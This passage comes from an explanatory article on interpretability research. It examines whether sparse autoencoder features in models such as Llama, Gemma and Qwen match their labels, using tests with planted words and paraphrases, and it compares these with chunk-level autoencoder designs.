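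The result depends on treating the variation as noise. If reasoning came in a few recurring kinds, each with its own strong direction, a dictionary could give each kind a feature and lose little. The mathematics also doesn't require $v_1$ to be a word. If a model had one direction for reasoning itself, active whatever the wording, that direction would survive just as well. The theorem therefore explains why sparse features follow whatever is constant in a set of texts, but only experiments can show whether the constant part is a cue or a concept. Ma and colleagues fairly present the theorem as motivation for their tests.

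### When the label and the trigger differ

Reasoning is unusually vague, but features with more concrete labels fail the same attacks. The "coff" feature, for example, fired on "coffin". In the same replication on Llama 3.1 8B, Ronge and colleagues also report three more abstract features whose behaviour matched their labels, for sadness and regret, hypothetical statements, and lists. When they amplified the sadness feature, the model completed a sentence about the best thing that had ever happened to it with a sad story.

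Those three passed an easier test than the one used on the reasoning features. The sadness feature fired on words such as "grief" and "sorrow", and the feature for hypotheticals fired most strongly on "have" after "would". A story of loss without any emotion words, or a hypothetical in another grammatical form, would have been a harder test of the labels.

The table lists features that failed. The labels from He and colleagues come from an early version of their labelling model, and they found the narrower trigger after training the model further.

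| Label | What activates the feature | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | The letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" | Ronge and colleagues |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | The word "exposure", including in photography | Ronge and colleagues |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" alone | Ronge and colleagues |
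| Climate change and its impacts | About 97% of all tokens | Ronge and colleagues |
| HTML tags and their attributes | Tags for superscript text | He and colleagues |
| Naval ships and their specifications | The building, commissioning and fate of ships, particularly in the Royal Navy | He and colleagues |

The two attacks catch different errors here. Planting "exposure" in a text about cameras reveals that the feature responds to more than its label describes. The last two labels are too broad, which can be shown by writing text that fits the label but lacks what activates the feature. None of the texts written from those two labels activated the feature, whereas all of those written from the corrected labels did.

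He and colleagues tested labels for the family of Llama autoencoders that Ronge and colleagues used, and their results give some idea of how common such errors are. Texts written from the default public labels activated the feature 34% of the time in one layer and 28% in another. The figures were 54% and 47% for labels by GPT-5, and 58% and 52% for labels from He and colleagues' own method.

Labels also distinguish related features poorly. One layer of Llama has five features with labels about coffee, such as "cafés and coffee culture" and "coffee and its cultural significance". Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to fit each label. Only two of the five lists activated their own feature more than the other four features. A researcher who picked one of these features by its label and tested it in Japanese might blame the language for a failure that would also have occurred in English.

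### How far the Llama results bear on Claude

Ronge and colleagues assume that models with similar tasks, data and design learn similar features, so they call their results indicative of Anthropic's work. Some structures do recur across models, such as the antonym circuit that researchers found in both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama.

Failure rates in Llama, however, are weak evidence about Claude, because the rate can differ greatly even between two Gemma models with dictionaries of the same width. In Ma and colleagues' word test, 58–66% of candidates in Gemma 3 4B showed a large rise on the maths dataset, compared with only 2% in Gemma 2 2B. The largest Claude dictionary is also about a thousand times as wide as the Llama ones.

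The Llama failures don't count directly against the features that Templeton and colleagues checked by hand, such as the bridge feature, which passed a test in several scripts. The replication does more damage to general claims, because it shows that a dictionary can supply convincing demonstrations while other features in it, with equally sensible labels, respond to fragments of words. Anyone who relies on a Claude feature that nobody has tested individually should therefore test it with both planted words and paraphrases first.

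### Features for chunks of text

The failures described so far all come from autoencoders that encode one token at a time. In *Beyond Token Scale* (September 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained autoencoders on the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. In a 128-token chunk, each word contributes less than 1% of the average, so a single cue has much less influence. The Mean-Chunk design reconstructs the chunk's own average, Cross-Chunk predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk, and Joint-Chunk does both.

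The researchers compared these with two token-level designs, BatchTopK and Temporal, the second of which encourages neighbouring tokens to share features. All the dictionaries had 65,536 features and were trained on the same layer of Qwen3.5 9B and the same billion tokens. A language model judged 1,000 random features from each dictionary. It found that 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features and 17.2% of BatchTopK's represented a concept that no simple surface rule could explain.

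Because "reasoning" is vague, their reasoning test uses five narrower relations: backtracking, planning, cause and effect, conditional assumptions, and generalising from examples. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 500 passages for each relation. The researchers used 400 to choose the best feature in each dictionary, and set its cutoff so that it fired on at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents. For each of the other 100 passages, DeepSeek wrote a cue-free version that kept the relation but none of its usual words, and a cue-only version that dropped the relation but kept the topic, the setting and the words that had activated the token-level features.

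Mean-Chunk's feature fired on 66% of cue-free backtracking passages, while the features from both token-level designs fired on fewer than 5%. These features had been selected for backtracking alone, so token-level features can't be failing only because "reasoning" is broad.

Wang and colleagues report that Mean-Chunk also rejects cue-only passages. Their summary score averages the share of cue-free passages detected and the share of cue-only passages rejected, over all five relations. Three versions of Joint-Chunk scored 59–64%, BatchTopK scored 47% and Temporal scored 26%. A feature that never fired would score 50%, so the chunk-level result is modest and the token-level results are below that baseline. The Joint-Chunk features fired on 18 to 28 percentage points more of the cue-free passages than of the cue-only ones. BatchTopK's fired on 7 points fewer, and Temporal's on 48 points fewer.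 Temporal had the highest detection rate on the original passages, so a high detection rate there is weak evidence of what a feature responds to.

The comparison is lopsided, though, because the researchers built both sets of passages around words that activate the token-level features and designed none to target the chunk-level features. They defend this as realistic, since someone searching for examples of reasoning wants to find those without the obvious words. That is a good argument for using the chunk-level features in a search, but a weaker one for the claim that they represent backtracking.

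Part of the gap also comes from the scoring. A token-level feature counted as firing if it exceeded its cutoff on any token in the passage, so one stray word among hundreds could trigger it. When the researchers averaged BatchTopK's activations over 128-token chunks and reset the cutoff, its backtracking feature rejected 24 percentage points more of the cue-only passages. But it also detected 31 points fewer of the original passages, so averaging afterwards does not replace training on chunks.

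Mean-Chunk's feature may still depend on vocabulary, but on a wider range of words. Stories about backtracking tend to mention obstacles, failed attempts and alternatives, even when they don't use "wait" or "instead". Averaged word vectors recovered emotions from stories that never named them, so they would be a natural baseline for a feature that encodes an average. The matching attack would take the words that contribute most to Mean-Chunk's own backtracking feature, remove them from passages where someone changes course, and add them to passages where nobody does.
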